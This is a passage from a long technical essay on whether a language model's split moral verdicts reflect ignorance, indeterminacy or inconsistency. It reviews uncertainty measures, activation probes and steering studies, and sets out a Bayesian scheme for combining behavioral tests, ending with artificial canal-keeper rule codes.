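Confidence varied more between models than between moral dimensions. Most of the Gemma models were confident throughout, while the Llama models tended to be less so. People strongly prefer saving more lives but are quite uncertain whether the car should swerve or stay on course, whereas most of the models were about equally confident on both. This suggests that an even split often reflects how developers built and trained a model more than the kind of question. However, an average over 1,000 scenarios could hide a few borderline ones.

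The study also reports mutual information, but not between answers and variants. Its equations average over scenarios:

$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} p_x\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} H(p_x)$$

Here $p_x$ is the probability that one model gives to "1" in scenario *x*, and *N* is the number of scenarios. Suppose a model always saves the larger group, with complete certainty, and this means choosing "1" in half the scenarios and "2" in the other half. The average probability of "1" is then 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. The average entropy on a single scenario, or *conditional entropy*, is zero, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Two variants that flatly contradict each other would give the same figure, even though this model is certain in every scenario. In this study, high mutual information means that the answer depends heavily on the scenario, and does not measure ignorance about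 one case.

In the study's main experiment, the researchers used *dropout*, randomly switching off 5 or 10 percent of the attention weights while the models answered. These weights control how much each part of the text influences the processing of the rest. Total entropy and mutual information rose significantly, but conditional entropy hardly changed, so on average dropout did not make the models more hesitant about individual scenarios. Total entropy rises when a model's choices between "1" and "2" become more even overall, so perhaps dropout weakened a tendency to favor one of the two labels.

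Dropout also brought most of the models' preferences closer to those in a large survey of people. Kwon and colleagues attribute this mainly to reduced overconfidence. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the unchanged conditional entropy, which should have risen if the models had become less sure of each answer.

A tester could use dropout to get the standard split for a single amputation. The tester would ask the model about it many times, switch off a different random set of weights each time, and treat each version as a variant. The result still wouldn't show which of the four cases in the table applies, because high or low mutual information would fit any of them.

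### Comparing a small model with a large one

An earlier method uses a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compared the next-word predictions of pairs of small and large models on ordinary text. It labeled the small model's uncertainty epistemic if the large model was confident and "aleatoric-like" if it was not. For example, a small model may be unsure how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in", but a model that knows more geography will be confident, because the sentence has one natural ending. After just "Vänern is", many continuations are reasonable, so even a very knowledgeable model should be unsure.

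They then trained simple classifiers to predict this label from the small model's internal activations, without access to the large model. With LLaMA models of 7 and 65 billion parameters, the classifiers scored 0.93 on Wikipedia articles, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers trained only on Wikipedia scored 0.79 to 0.88 on computer code, parliamentary proceedings and a question-and-answer forum. These scores come from an easier version of the task that left out words the large model was moderately unsure about. Including those words lowered accuracy from about 85 percent to about 75.

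The researchers also tried a method that needs no second model. They put the text in the prompt twice and completed the first copy with one of the small model's own guesses. The guess should shift the model's prediction toward it if the model lacks a fact, but have little effect if the model has learned that the text could continue in several ways. This method separated the two labels moderately well for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with scores of 0.68 to 0.71, but did barely better than chance for the Pythia family of models.

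Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the second label is a catch-all that also covers words on which both models are ignorant. If both models were undecided about the middle of the amputation series, that would establish very little. A confident large model would be more informative, since it would suggest that the small one had missed something, but what it missed might be only the majority opinion. In the slaveholding example, a larger model would match the writings more closely without coming any nearer to the moral truth. The models in this experiment are now several generations old, and a far more capable one could replace the larger model. Its answers about lakes would be more reliable, but nobody has established that its answers about amputations would be too.

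The repeated-guess method has a similar weakness. A model trained on many arguments on both sides of a moral question may ignore a suggested verdict because it has learned that people disagree, even if the question has an answer.

### Questions with several acceptable answers

Most methods for measuring uncertainty aim only to flag answers that are likely to be wrong, not to make the full split. Researchers have usually tested them on questions with one correct answer, and several recent experiments show that they work less well on other questions. Tomov and colleagues checked how well each measure ranked questions by epistemic uncertainty, as their formula defines it. They used six versions of three small open models for the first two rows of the table, and treated the three models as variants for the third. Each entry is the probability that the measure ranks two questions in the right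 order, so 0.5 is chance.

| Measure | One correct answer (TriviaQA) | Several answers (MAQA\*) | Several answers (AmbigQA\*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of answers grouped by meaning | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Mutual information between models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Mutual information was the best and most consistent measure on questions with one answer, but it did no better than chance on MAQA\*. On the questions whose answers were most evenly spread, several measures got the order wrong more than half the time.

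Part of this collapse may come from how the researchers defined ignorance. A model that always answers "oxygen" to the fire-triangle question is never wrong, but its answers are far from the Wikipedia frequencies, so it counts as having high epistemic uncertainty. A measure that treated its consistency as a sign of low epistemic uncertainty would score worse.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, avoided this problem by accepting any valid answer. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set had one correct answer. The second had several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third was too vague to answer, and only a request for clarification counted as correct. They tested 16 measures on five models from 2024 and 2025. They scored each measure by how well it picked out the wrong answers,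 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

All 16 methods did worse when some questions had several answers or were vague. The entropy of answers grouped by meaning scored 0.59 on single-answer questions, 0.43 on questions with several answers, and 0.44 on a mix of vague and single-answer questions. Stated confidence scored 0.61, 0.26 and 0.42 on the same three sets.

Questions with several valid answers made the models look too uncertain. A model that has learned about both factions and names each half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as if it were guessing between a right answer and a wrong one. Cases in the middle of the amputation series would have the same effect if Wright is correct that a competent speaker may give either verdict there. Vague questions made the models look too certain, because their responses almost never included a clarifying question and instead gave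 a confident answer to one reading. In the missing-consent case, a model that assumes a refusal without stating it would give a firm no, and a tester who examined only intermediate verdicts would never discover the missing fact.

Goloburda and colleagues therefore doubt that the sources of uncertainty divide neatly into epistemic and aleatoric. Clarifying a vague question can remove its uncertainty, and the variety of correct answers to an open question is not noise. They did not test models that reason at length before answering.

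Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that giving an error detector information about which questions are ambiguous generally helped, but ambiguity is itself hard to detect. On AmbigQA, classifiers trained to recognize ambiguous questions scored 0.69 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. For one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy of answers grouped by meaning scored only 0.54 alone, so high entropy was barely a sign of ambiguity. The researchers also tested a measure built to isolate epistemic uncertainty, which puts a model's earlier answers into the prompt and checks whether its next answer depends on them. With Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, this measure scored 0.01 at picking out wrong answers and entropy scored 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance.

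Their smallest question set, the closest to moral disputes, consists of yes-or-no questions, many with conflicting evidence, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" When the researchers gave the error detector for Qwen3-14B labels showing which questions were contested, its score rose from 0.50 to 0.97. But both "yes" and "no" counted as correct on those questions, so the detector had in effect learned which answers could not be marked wrong. Scoring moral questions this way would assume that nobody can be mistaken about a contested one. In the slaveholding society, where a tenth of the passages condemned slavery, "permissible" would count as a correct answer.

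## Whether internal representations separate contested from unknown cases

A calculation based on a model's probabilities can't distinguish the missing-consent case from the mid-series case if the model gives 50 percent for both. But the model computes those probabilities from many thousands of internal numbers, called *activations*, which may differ between the two cases even when the probabilities match. Researchers look for such differences with a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from the activations it produces. The classifiers that Ahdritz and colleagues trained were probes.

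A useful probe for moral verdicts would separate questions whose answer the model doesn't know from questions that have no determinate answer. Nobody appears to have published one. The closest experiments used invented and fictional places, underspecified factual questions, and conflicts between moral theories.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

Suppose a tester has written 1,000 cases, half of them with a missing fact and half from the middle of a sorites series. A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, and each layer produces several thousand activations for every token. The tester runs each case through the model, records the activations at one layer, and fits an equation such as

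$$P(\text{borderline} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* gives each activation a weight, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the predictions fit the tester's labels, and leaves the language model unchanged. A probe with more weights than training cases can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so only its accuracy on new cases is informative.

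High accuracy on new cases shows that the activations contain something that distinguishes the two groups of texts, but not what that something is. If the sorites cases all mention a number and the others don't, a probe can score 100 percent by detecting numbers. High accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it gives a verdict. Low accuracy is hard to interpret too, because the tester may have chosen the wrong layer, or the model may encode the distinction in a form that a weighted sum can't pick out.

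Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that a probe's score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain about a statement, or only that the probe can't classify it.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

Most earlier probes for truth had two labels, so they had to treat every statement as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a third. On their definition, a statement φ is "neither" for a model if what the model has learned, *K*, gives too little support to φ and too little to its negation:

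$$P(\varphi \mid K) < \zeta \quad \text{and} \quad P(\neg\varphi \mid K) < \xi$$

where ζ and ξ are thresholds. The definition puts very different statements in one class. The paper itself lists claims about things absent from the training data, contested claims and underspecified claims together, and these are the kinds of case that a tester of moral verdicts wants to separate.

The statements in the experiments concerned cities, medicines and word definitions, and "neither" covered only statements about things the researchers had invented, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They trained separate probes to recognize true, false and invented statements, using the activations for every token instead of only the last. They then combined the three probes and converted the scores into a set of labels that should include the correct one at a chosen rate. A set with several labels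 indicates uncertainty, and an empty set indicates that the statement is too unusual to classify. This would help with moral cases, since a probe could return an empty set for a borderline amputation instead of forcing it into a class.

Across 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, the combined probe classified statements better than the older two-label probes, both overall and on a topic it had not been trained on. The older probes often confidently classified invented statements as true or false, even though they had the option to withhold a label. The directions in the activations that marked truth and falsehood were not opposites, since together they had an effective rank of 1.93, and a single scale from false to true would give about 1.

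Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models encode a third signal, distinct from both true and false. This signal could represent a lack of knowledge or the strangeness of words like "Staakess". They acknowledge that someone still needs to check whether their invented statements capture how models represent unknown, ambiguous or context-dependent facts. A probe of this kind that labeled the mid-series amputation "neither" would therefore not show whether the model lacks an answer or treats the question as having none.

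### Invented cities and fictional cities

A follow-up study, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), compares two kinds of "neither" statement: invented statements like those above, and statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." The invented city is probably absent from a model's training data, which likely includes plenty of text about Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob SquarePants. The invented statements are therefore roughly analogous to unknown matters, and the fictional ones to familiar questions that no fact about the real world settles.

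The researchers trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabeled one kind of "neither" statement as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many statements it classified differently. If fictional statements form a compact group in the activations, the new probe can classify them as true with little effect on how it classifies statements about real cities. If invented statements are scattered among the true and false ones, relabeling them should change more of the probe's classifications.

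The first version of the study, *Representational Stability of Truth* (November 2025), covered 16 models. Relabeling invented statements flipped up to 40.6 percent of truth judgments, while relabeling fictional statements flipped at most 8.2 percent. A control that used random numbers in place of activations flipped up to 7.3 percent. This looks like a large difference between unknown statements and fictional ones.

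The revised version, with 21 models, mostly removes it. That version includes a second set of invented names, with letter patterns taken from fictional names instead of real ones. It also reports how many true statements the retrained probe stopped classifying as true and how many it started classifying as true. The lower rows of this table are the sums of those two counts.

| Statements relabeled as true | Cities | Medicines | Word definitions |
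|---|---|---|---|
| Invented (first version) | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Fictional (first version) | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Invented, patterned on real names (revised) | 4.3% | 8.6% | 15.0% |
| Invented, patterned on fictional names (revised) | 3.3% | 5.4% | 10.5% |
| Fictional (revised) | 4.3% | 5.9% | 12.3% |
| Random numbers (revised) | 2.6% | 4.3% | 7.8% |

The versions differ in their models and statements, so the rows are not strictly comparable between them. Within the revised version, the fairest comparison may be between fictional statements and invented ones with similar letter patterns, because the two sets are also about the same size for word definitions (2,448 and 2,394 statements). In that comparison, fictional statements changed slightly more judgments in all three topics. Dies and colleagues focus on true statements that the probe stopped classifying as true. By that measure,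 invented statements had an equal or larger effect for medicines and definitions, but all the effects were small, with typical rates below 8 percent. The original contrast between 40 and 8 percent is therefore weak evidence that activations separate the two kinds of statement.

Their experiment on the models' answers showed a clearer difference. They put 100 "neither" statements in front of a true one and asked whether the true statement was true, false or neither. After reading invented statements about cities, the typical model withdrew its earlier "true" for just over half of the statements it had accepted. After reading fictional ones, it did so for 27 percent. Some models may simply have taken the nonsense statements as a cue to answer "neither".

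Dies and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4 to suggest themes among the true statements that were easiest to dislodge. The themes included obscure words, such as "ptomaine", in 15 of the 21 models and loosely related pairs, such as "A violin is a string", in 12. If this exploratory result holds up, instability can't distinguish ignorance from a borderline case, because both produce it.

Neither kind of statement closely matches a moral question. The city of Staakess does not exist, so a model cannot be missing facts about it, whereas the woman in the missing-consent case either agreed or refused. Bikini Bottom has a definite location within its story. Neither kind of statement involves a borderline case like the mid-series amputation, and the researchers leave disputed claims for later work.

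### Neurons that respond to underspecified questions

The missing-consent case is more like an ambiguous question than an invented city, because one extra detail would settle it. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), probes separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with 91 to 97 percent accuracy in three open models. For example, "Who was the president in 1989?" is ambiguous until "in Russia" is added. Most of the signal came from very few of a layer's activations (called neurons in the paper). One neuron was enough in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and three in LLaMA 3.1 8B. The same neurons stood out in two separate sets of questions.

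The researchers then altered those neurons while the models read ambiguous questions they normally answered directly. On one set of questions, LLaMA declined to answer or asked for clarification 52 percent of the time, Mistral 18 percent and Gemma 13 percent. Altering the neurons in the opposite direction made the models answer questions they had previously declined.

There is a simpler explanation for the probes' accuracy. The clear questions were rewrites with context added, so they tended to be longer. Zhang and colleagues averaged each activation over all the tokens in the question. In many language models, a few activations have enormous values at the first token of a text and much smaller ones afterward. If an activation is *M* at the first token and close to zero elsewhere, its average over *T* tokens is about

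$$\frac{M}{T}$$

This falls from *M*/10 to *M*/12 when a question grows from 10 tokens to 12, so a probe could use that one activation to measure length. The ambiguity neurons may be of this kind, which would explain why so few suffice, why they are the same in both sets, and why probes could detect the signal within the first five layers. The researchers checked that probes using only these neurons classified 89 to 98 percent of ordinary trivia questions as clear, but a probe that measured length could pass that check if the trivia questions were long enough.

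Question length alone doesn't explain why altering the neurons changed the models' responses, although an activation with very large values may affect many kinds of behavior. A simple control would add words to a question without making it less ambiguous, as in "Who was the president in 1989, I wonder?", and test whether the probe still classifies it as ambiguous.

Even a probe that passed this control would only distinguish the missing-consent case from fully described cases, not moral ignorance from indeterminacy. The steering experiment also counted refusals and requests for clarification together. A tester needs to count them separately, because only the missing-consent case warrants a request for clarification.

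### Conflict between moral theories

Huang and colleagues tracked which moral theory each step of a model's written reasoning drew on. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) looked for the theories in activations instead. It used a benchmark with separate sets of scenarios for deontology (the ethics of rules and duties), utilitarianism, virtue, justice and everyday moral intuition. For each set, Xu and colleagues trained probes to predict the benchmark's answers from the activations of six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

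If models represented only a general sense of good and bad, a probe trained on one set of scenarios should work about equally well on the others. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on deontology classified 67 percent of virtue scenarios correctly, but one trained on everyday intuition classified only 51 percent of justice scenarios correctly, where guessing gives about 50 percent. The probes still gave high-confidence predictions on new sets where they did badly.

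Xu and colleagues then measured how strongly the probes for deontology and utilitarianism disagreed about a scenario. If their predicted probabilities are $p_d$ and $p_u$, and a probe's confidence is $c = 2|p - 0.5|$, the conflict score is

$$C = |p_d - p_u| \times \min(c_d, c_u)$$

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a conflict score of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If either probe gives 0.5, the score is zero. The researchers sampled ten answers to each scenario at a temperature of 1.2 and calculated the entropy of the model's choices. Entropy was higher where the conflict score was high, with correlations of 0.36 for Mistral-7B, 0.29 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B. Squaring these modest correlations suggests that conflict accounts for about 8 to 13 percent of the variation in entropy. The share over all scenarios may be smaller, because the researchers compared only high-conflict and low-conflict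 scenarios.

Xu and colleagues found that when they paraphrased scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the two versions were only weakly correlated, so the probes had partly learned the benchmark's phrasing. Shifting activations along the directions the probes had found changed the models' preference for option A or B but did not improve their moral answers. Xu and colleagues also have not ruled out that difficult scenarios cause both the conflict and the unstable answers. Because the probes were overconfident on unfamiliar sets, some apparent conflicts may just be one probe failing on a kind of scenario it never trained on.

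Even a better probe that did detect conflict between moral theories would not identify indeterminacy. The amputation that saves a billion lives breaks a rule against maiming people but has excellent consequences, so its conflict score should be high, yet the series assumes that the act is clearly permissible. The long-argument case should also produce conflict, because it sets a promise against a bodily harm, even though it has an answer. Conversely, Darryl's 30 seconds in the park is borderline mainly because nobody can say exactly how much inattention is too much, which need not involve any conflict between duties and consequences.

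### Familiarity and a two-by-two design

Familiarity is probably the main confound for any probe meant to separate contested questions from unknown ones. Training text contains a lot of discussion of abortion and euthanasia, but nothing about whether a woman in a newly written story agreed to lose her arm. A probe trained on contested questions and obscure unknowns could therefore succeed by detecting which topics were common in the training text.

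Measurements by Dies and colleagues show how strong such a cue can be. In Llama-3.3-70B, the average probability of the tokens naming a location was 0.25 for true statements about cities, 0.18 for fictional ones and 0.02 for invented ones. A probe could use this difference to separate invented statements from the rest without any information about whether the statements have a truth value.

A tester can separate familiarity from indeterminacy by varying them independently. The safest questions to start with are outside ethics, where people are less likely to dispute which cases are borderline.

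| | Unknown, but with a determinate answer | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|
| Widely discussed | Did Richard III have his nephews killed? | Is a man with thinning hair bald? |
| Newly written | Is the number of marbles in this jar even? | Is a scarf with 40 dropped stitches ruined? |

The scarf question would come from a new sorites series that runs from one dropped stitch to a thousand. The tester needs many questions in each cell, and can then train a probe on famous borderline cases and newly written unknowns. In these two cells, the familiar questions are also the indeterminate ones, so the probe can use either property to separate them. Testing it on the other two cells shows which property it used. A probe that relied on indeterminacy would classify nearly all of those questions correctly, while one that relied entirely on familiarity would get nearly all of them wrong, classifying Richard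 III's guilt as indeterminate and the scarf question as unknown.

If the probe relies on familiarity, the tester can train a new one on equal numbers of examples from all four cells. Familiarity then doesn't help predict the label, so a probe that scores well on new topics must be using something else.

The probe could still be detecting vocabulary, since words such as "bald" and "ruined" appear only in the right-hand column. The tester can check this with the ends of the series. A scarf with one dropped stitch is not ruined and a scarf with a thousand is, so the probe should classify both questions as settled, even though they use the same wording as the borderline cases. The left-hand column needs settled counterparts too, such as a jar whose description gives the exact number of marbles. The tester should also use series whose borderline cases fall at different numbers, or the probe may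 learn to associate "40" with borderline cases.

The unknown column should include both cases with missing facts and long problems with determinate answers. Otherwise the probe might learn only to detect incomplete descriptions. It would then put the long-argument case in the same class as the mid-series case, because both descriptions are complete.

Familiarity is hard to measure. A tester can use token probabilities to detect strange names, but a new story in ordinary words may have quite high probabilities even if the model's training data contained nothing like it. If that data is public, the tester could search it for discussions of each topic. Otherwise, the tester can only estimate how often people write about the topic.

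### Testing on new topics

After training the probe on scarves, jars and kings, the tester can apply it to moral cases. The probe might group the mid-series amputation with the borderline scarf, and the missing-consent and long-argument cases with the unknown questions. That would suggest the model represents moral borderline cases somewhat as it represents other vague ones. If the probe failed to transfer, the result would be less informative, because the model might encode moral indeterminacy separately from other kinds.

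A probe's transfer to new topics is convincing only if those topics don't share an accidental feature with the old ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probes transferred from cities to medicines, but the "neither" statements contained invented words in both. Zhang and colleagues' ambiguity probes transferred between two sets of questions, but adding context had lengthened the clear questions in both. A moral test set should therefore have its own mixture of lengths, names and numbers, and include famous cases as well as new ones.

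Paraphrases also test transfer and take little effort to produce. A probe that classifies an amputation as borderline should still do so when the story uses "remove" instead of "amputate" or presents events in a different order. The probes for moral theories would have failed this test even on familiar topics.

### Changing the activations

A model may encode a distinction that has no effect on its answers. Researchers can test for an effect by shifting the model's activations along the direction a probe found, a technique called *steering*, and checking whether the answers change as predicted.

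Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used steering to study five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they averaged the activations for scenarios that involve it and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios. Steering 14 models along the resulting directions shifted their moral outputs in ways that matched the concern. This is better evidence than probe accuracy alone that the models use something related to these concerns. The failed steering experiment of Xu and colleagues did not provide such evidence. Their probes had learned to predict moral answers, but steering along the probes' directions affected the choice between A and B without improving those answers.

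If a direction separates unknown from indeterminate questions, shifting the missing-consent case toward "indeterminate" along it should make the model ask about her agreement less often. Shifting the mid-series case toward "unknown" should make the model start looking for further facts or arguments. The model should still judge the clearly wrong amputation that saves one life to be wrong after either shift.

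A general increase in hedging would not be enough, because a direction that made the model more cautious could cause it. A control used by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad would help. They shifted activations toward or away from truth and compared the effect on a sentence's correct ending with the effect on a random ending of the same length, which removed changes that affected every ending equally. They applied this test to the truth direction but not to the "neither" direction, so it remains open whether the "neither" direction influences what models write. For the amputations, a tester could compare requests for missing facts with equally long requests for something irrelevant, and steer along random directions of the same size.

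### Whose labels the probe learns

A tester who trains a probe has to label the training cases, and the probe's accuracy measures agreement with those labels. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that, for factual statements, a probe trained on human labels can reflect the labelers' knowledge instead of the model's. People label "Bissau is in Congo" false because they know it is, but a model that has never encountered Bissau may not represent the statement as false.

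In ethics, the labelers may also be wrong or disagree. Someone who accepts the assumptions of the amputation series might label the thousand-life case indeterminate. A utilitarian might call it clearly permissible, and an epistemicist would say it has an unknown answer. If a probe trained on the first person's labels reaches 95 percent accuracy, it has learned to reproduce that person's classification. Its accuracy is not evidence that the case is indeterminate. The same is true of a probe trained on questions that annotators called ambiguous, like those in the survey by Scherrer and colleagues.

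Testers can avoid part of the disagreement by labeling cases according to how they built them. An epistemicist and a critic of epistemicism can agree that one question omits the number of marbles and that another comes from the middle of a series for a vague word, even if they disagree about whether the second has a hidden answer. The tester still has to decide where the middle begins and ends. One option is to train the probe without the disputed cases and then see how it classifies them.

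Another test is to train two probes on the same activations, one with labels from people who think that many moral questions are indeterminate and one with labels from people who think that nearly all have answers. If both probes accurately predict their own group's labels on new cases, the activations contain enough information to reproduce either classification, and the probes' accuracy is no reason to prefer one classification to the other.

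## Combining the tests on one example

A probe can at best reproduce labels that somebody supplied, so a tester still has to rely mainly on behavioral tests. No single test separates all four explanations, but a tester can run several on the same case and combine the results. The table gives the result each explanation predicts when the model's first verdict is near 50 percent.

| Explanation | Rewording | Resolving facts | More reasoning | Asking why it is undecided | Two unrelated claims at 0.5 | Small improvement |
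|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual ignorance | Split stays the same | Verdict moves toward yes or no | Runs end in the middle, or firm but opposed if they assume different facts | "A fact is missing" | About 0.25 for both | Chooses the improved option |
| Moral ignorance | Split stays the same, unless the wording brings a new consideration to mind | No change | Runs converge if the model reasons well enough | "More thought would settle it" | About 0.25 for both | Chooses the improved option, if it goes by expected value |
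| Indeterminacy | Split stays the same, or wavers if either verdict is acceptable | No change | Runs end in the middle, or firm but opposed | "Neither would settle it" | About 0.5 for both, if Schiffer is right | May stay split |
| Inconsistency | Split shifts | Changes don't depend on relevance | Runs converge if reasoning corrects the error, otherwise firm but opposed | No stable reply | About 0.5, even for precise claims | May stay split, even against the original option |

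Statistical splits of uncertainty have no column because each of the four explanations can produce either high or low values. Probes also have no column, because nobody appears to have built a probe for this purpose.

Moral ignorance and indeterminacy have nearly the same entries in the first two columns. The other four can separate them, but three of those each depend on a shaky assumption: that the model's account of itself is more than a learned phrase, that Schiffer's theory of partial belief is correct, or that the model decides by expected value. Having the model reason more is therefore the main test for separating the two, and it works only if the model reasons well enough.

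### Three results and Bayes' rule

Suppose a tester runs the first three tests on a case whose description looks complete. The split stays the same under rewording, the likeliest resolving facts don't move it, and the reasoning runs don't converge. Bayes' rule turns these results into a probability for each explanation. If *E* is an explanation and $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the results, then

$$P(E \mid r_1, r_2, r_3) = \frac{P(E)\,P(r_1 \mid E)\,P(r_2 \mid E)\,P(r_3 \mid E)}{\text{the same product, summed over all four explanations}}$$

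Here $P(E)$ is the *prior*, the probability of explanation $E$ before any test, and each $P(r \mid E)$ is a *likelihood*, the probability of result $r$ if $E$ is correct. The likelihoods in the next table are invented, and each prior is 0.25.

| Explanation | Stable under rewording | No movement on resolving facts | No convergence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual ignorance | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.040 |
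| Moral ignorance | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.192 |
| Indeterminacy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.512 |
| Inconsistency | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.064 |

The 0.1 allows for a tester who adds the wrong facts. The 0.5 reflects the chance that every run fills in the missing fact the same way and so reaches the same verdict. For inconsistency, the 0.8 in the reasoning column is based on the assumption that the model's reasoning is as erratic as its answers.

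The four products sum to 0.808. The equal priors cancel, so the probability of indeterminacy is 0.512 / 0.808, or about 0.63. Applying the tests one at a time shows how each one affects this probability.

| Explanation | Before testing | After rewording | After resolving facts | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual ignorance | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Moral ignorance | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
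| Indeterminacy | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Inconsistency | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Rewording makes inconsistency much less likely but leaves the other three explanations tied. Adding facts nearly rules out factual ignorance and leaves moral ignorance tied with indeterminacy. Only the reasoning test separates those two, favoring indeterminacy by 0.8 to 0.3. After all three tests, there is still almost a one in four chance that the question has an answer the model has not found.

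The result depends heavily on the 0.3, which is the chance that the runs fail to converge on a question that has an answer. For a harder question, 0.6 might be more realistic, which lowers the probability of indeterminacy to 0.51 and raises that of moral ignorance to 0.38. At 0.8 the two are tied again, at 0.45 each. For a more capable model with a chance of only 0.05, indeterminacy rises to 0.79. The tester has observed the same behavior in every version, so these differences come entirely from the assumption about the model's ability.

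The result also depends on the priors. A utilitarian who thinks that moral questions almost always have answers might give indeterminacy a prior of 5 percent and divide the rest equally among the other explanations. With the original likelihoods, the posterior would then be 21 percent for indeterminacy and 51 percent for moral ignorance.

### Tests that share the same noise

The calculation multiplies the three likelihoods, which is correct only if the tests are independent once we know which explanation holds. Medical researchers have the same problem when they combine two tests for a disease. As *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains, if the tests are dependent, the accuracy of the second differs according to the result of the first. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* measures the dependence as the gap between how often two results occur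 together and how often they would if they were independent. For two results here, that gives

$$P(r_1, r_2 \mid E) = P(r_1 \mid E)\,P(r_2 \mid E) + \eta$$

where η is zero if the tests are independent.

Suppose a model is inconsistent because it favors whichever option comes first, but this habit affects only some cases. In the other cases, the split will probably survive both rewording and added facts. In the example, these two results have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 under inconsistency, so if they were independent, both would occur 8 percent of the time. If every split that survives rewording also survives added facts, both occur 20 percent of the time, and η is 0.12. The final probability of inconsistency then rises from 0.08 to 0.18, and the probability of indeterminacy falls to 0.57.

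Dependence can also have the opposite effect. A model that is steady under rewording may also reason more steadily, so the 0.8 probability of failing to converge could be too high for the inconsistent cases that reach this step.

The Reddit experiments suggest that such dependence is common. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva fitted a curve to how often a model's verdict changed after their edits, which included rewordings and persuasive remarks. The predicted chance of a change was 15 to 25 percent, depending on the model, when the model's repeated answers to the original post hardly varied (normalized entropy of about 0.05), and 35 to 55 percent when they varied a lot (0.4). This variation therefore affects both tests that reword a case and tests that add to it. It may also affect the reasoning test, since models re-checked their conclusions most on the posts where their verdicts were least stable.

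Multiplying is even more misleading when a tester repeats one kind of test. In the example, a stable result is four times as likely under indeterminacy as under inconsistency. A tester who gets stable results from three rewordings and multiplies the ratios would get odds of 64 to 1 against inconsistency. But if the inconsistency comes from the order of the options and no rewording changes that order, the second and third rewordings add almost no evidence.

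### Artificial codes with known labels

To replace the invented likelihoods with measured ones, a tester would need cases where the correct explanation is known. Medicine has a partial substitute for such cases when a disease has no definitive test. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, researchers can treat the true condition as unobserved and estimate each test's accuracy from the patterns of results, but the estimates can be biased if the researchers ignore dependence between the tests. With moral cases, the method might also produce four groups without showing which one is the indeterminate group.

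An alternative is to write artificial codes of rules and ask what they imply. Nobody appears to have run the design proposed here. Its code is a rulebook for canal keepers, who sometimes flood one person's field to protect houses downstream. The question is always whether the code allows a keeper to flood the field.

| Code | Rules and facts | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | A keeper may flood the field if the owner agreed and may not if the owner refused. The case omits the owner's reply. | Depends on the reply |
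| Long derivation | Twelve rules, each of which uses the result of the one before, lead to a verdict. | May not |
| Silent | A keeper may flood the field to save 100 houses or more and may not to save ten or fewer. The flood would save 50. | The code implies neither verdict |
| Immediate verdict | A keeper may never flood a field at night. It is midnight. | May not |

The silent code has the same kind of gap as Wright's invented word "dommal". Soames (2023), in *The Possibility of Partial Definition*, gives a similar example, the color word "bluege", whose rules don't cover a shade midway between blue and green. He argues that even someone who knew all the relevant facts could not know whether that shade is bluege. Some philosophers deny that such words are possible, but the label for the silent code doesn't depend on that dispute, because it requires only what legal theorists call a normative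 gap. Rodríguez describes this as a case that a system of rules connects with none of the possible solutions.

The prompt must rule out two conventions that would fill the gap. Under a common legal rule, anything not forbidden is permitted, so the keeper could flood the field. Under the "closed-world" convention in many logic datasets, anything that can't be proved counts as false, which would make "the keeper may flood the field" false. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020), an early study that generated rulebooks automatically, used the closed-world convention for its labels.

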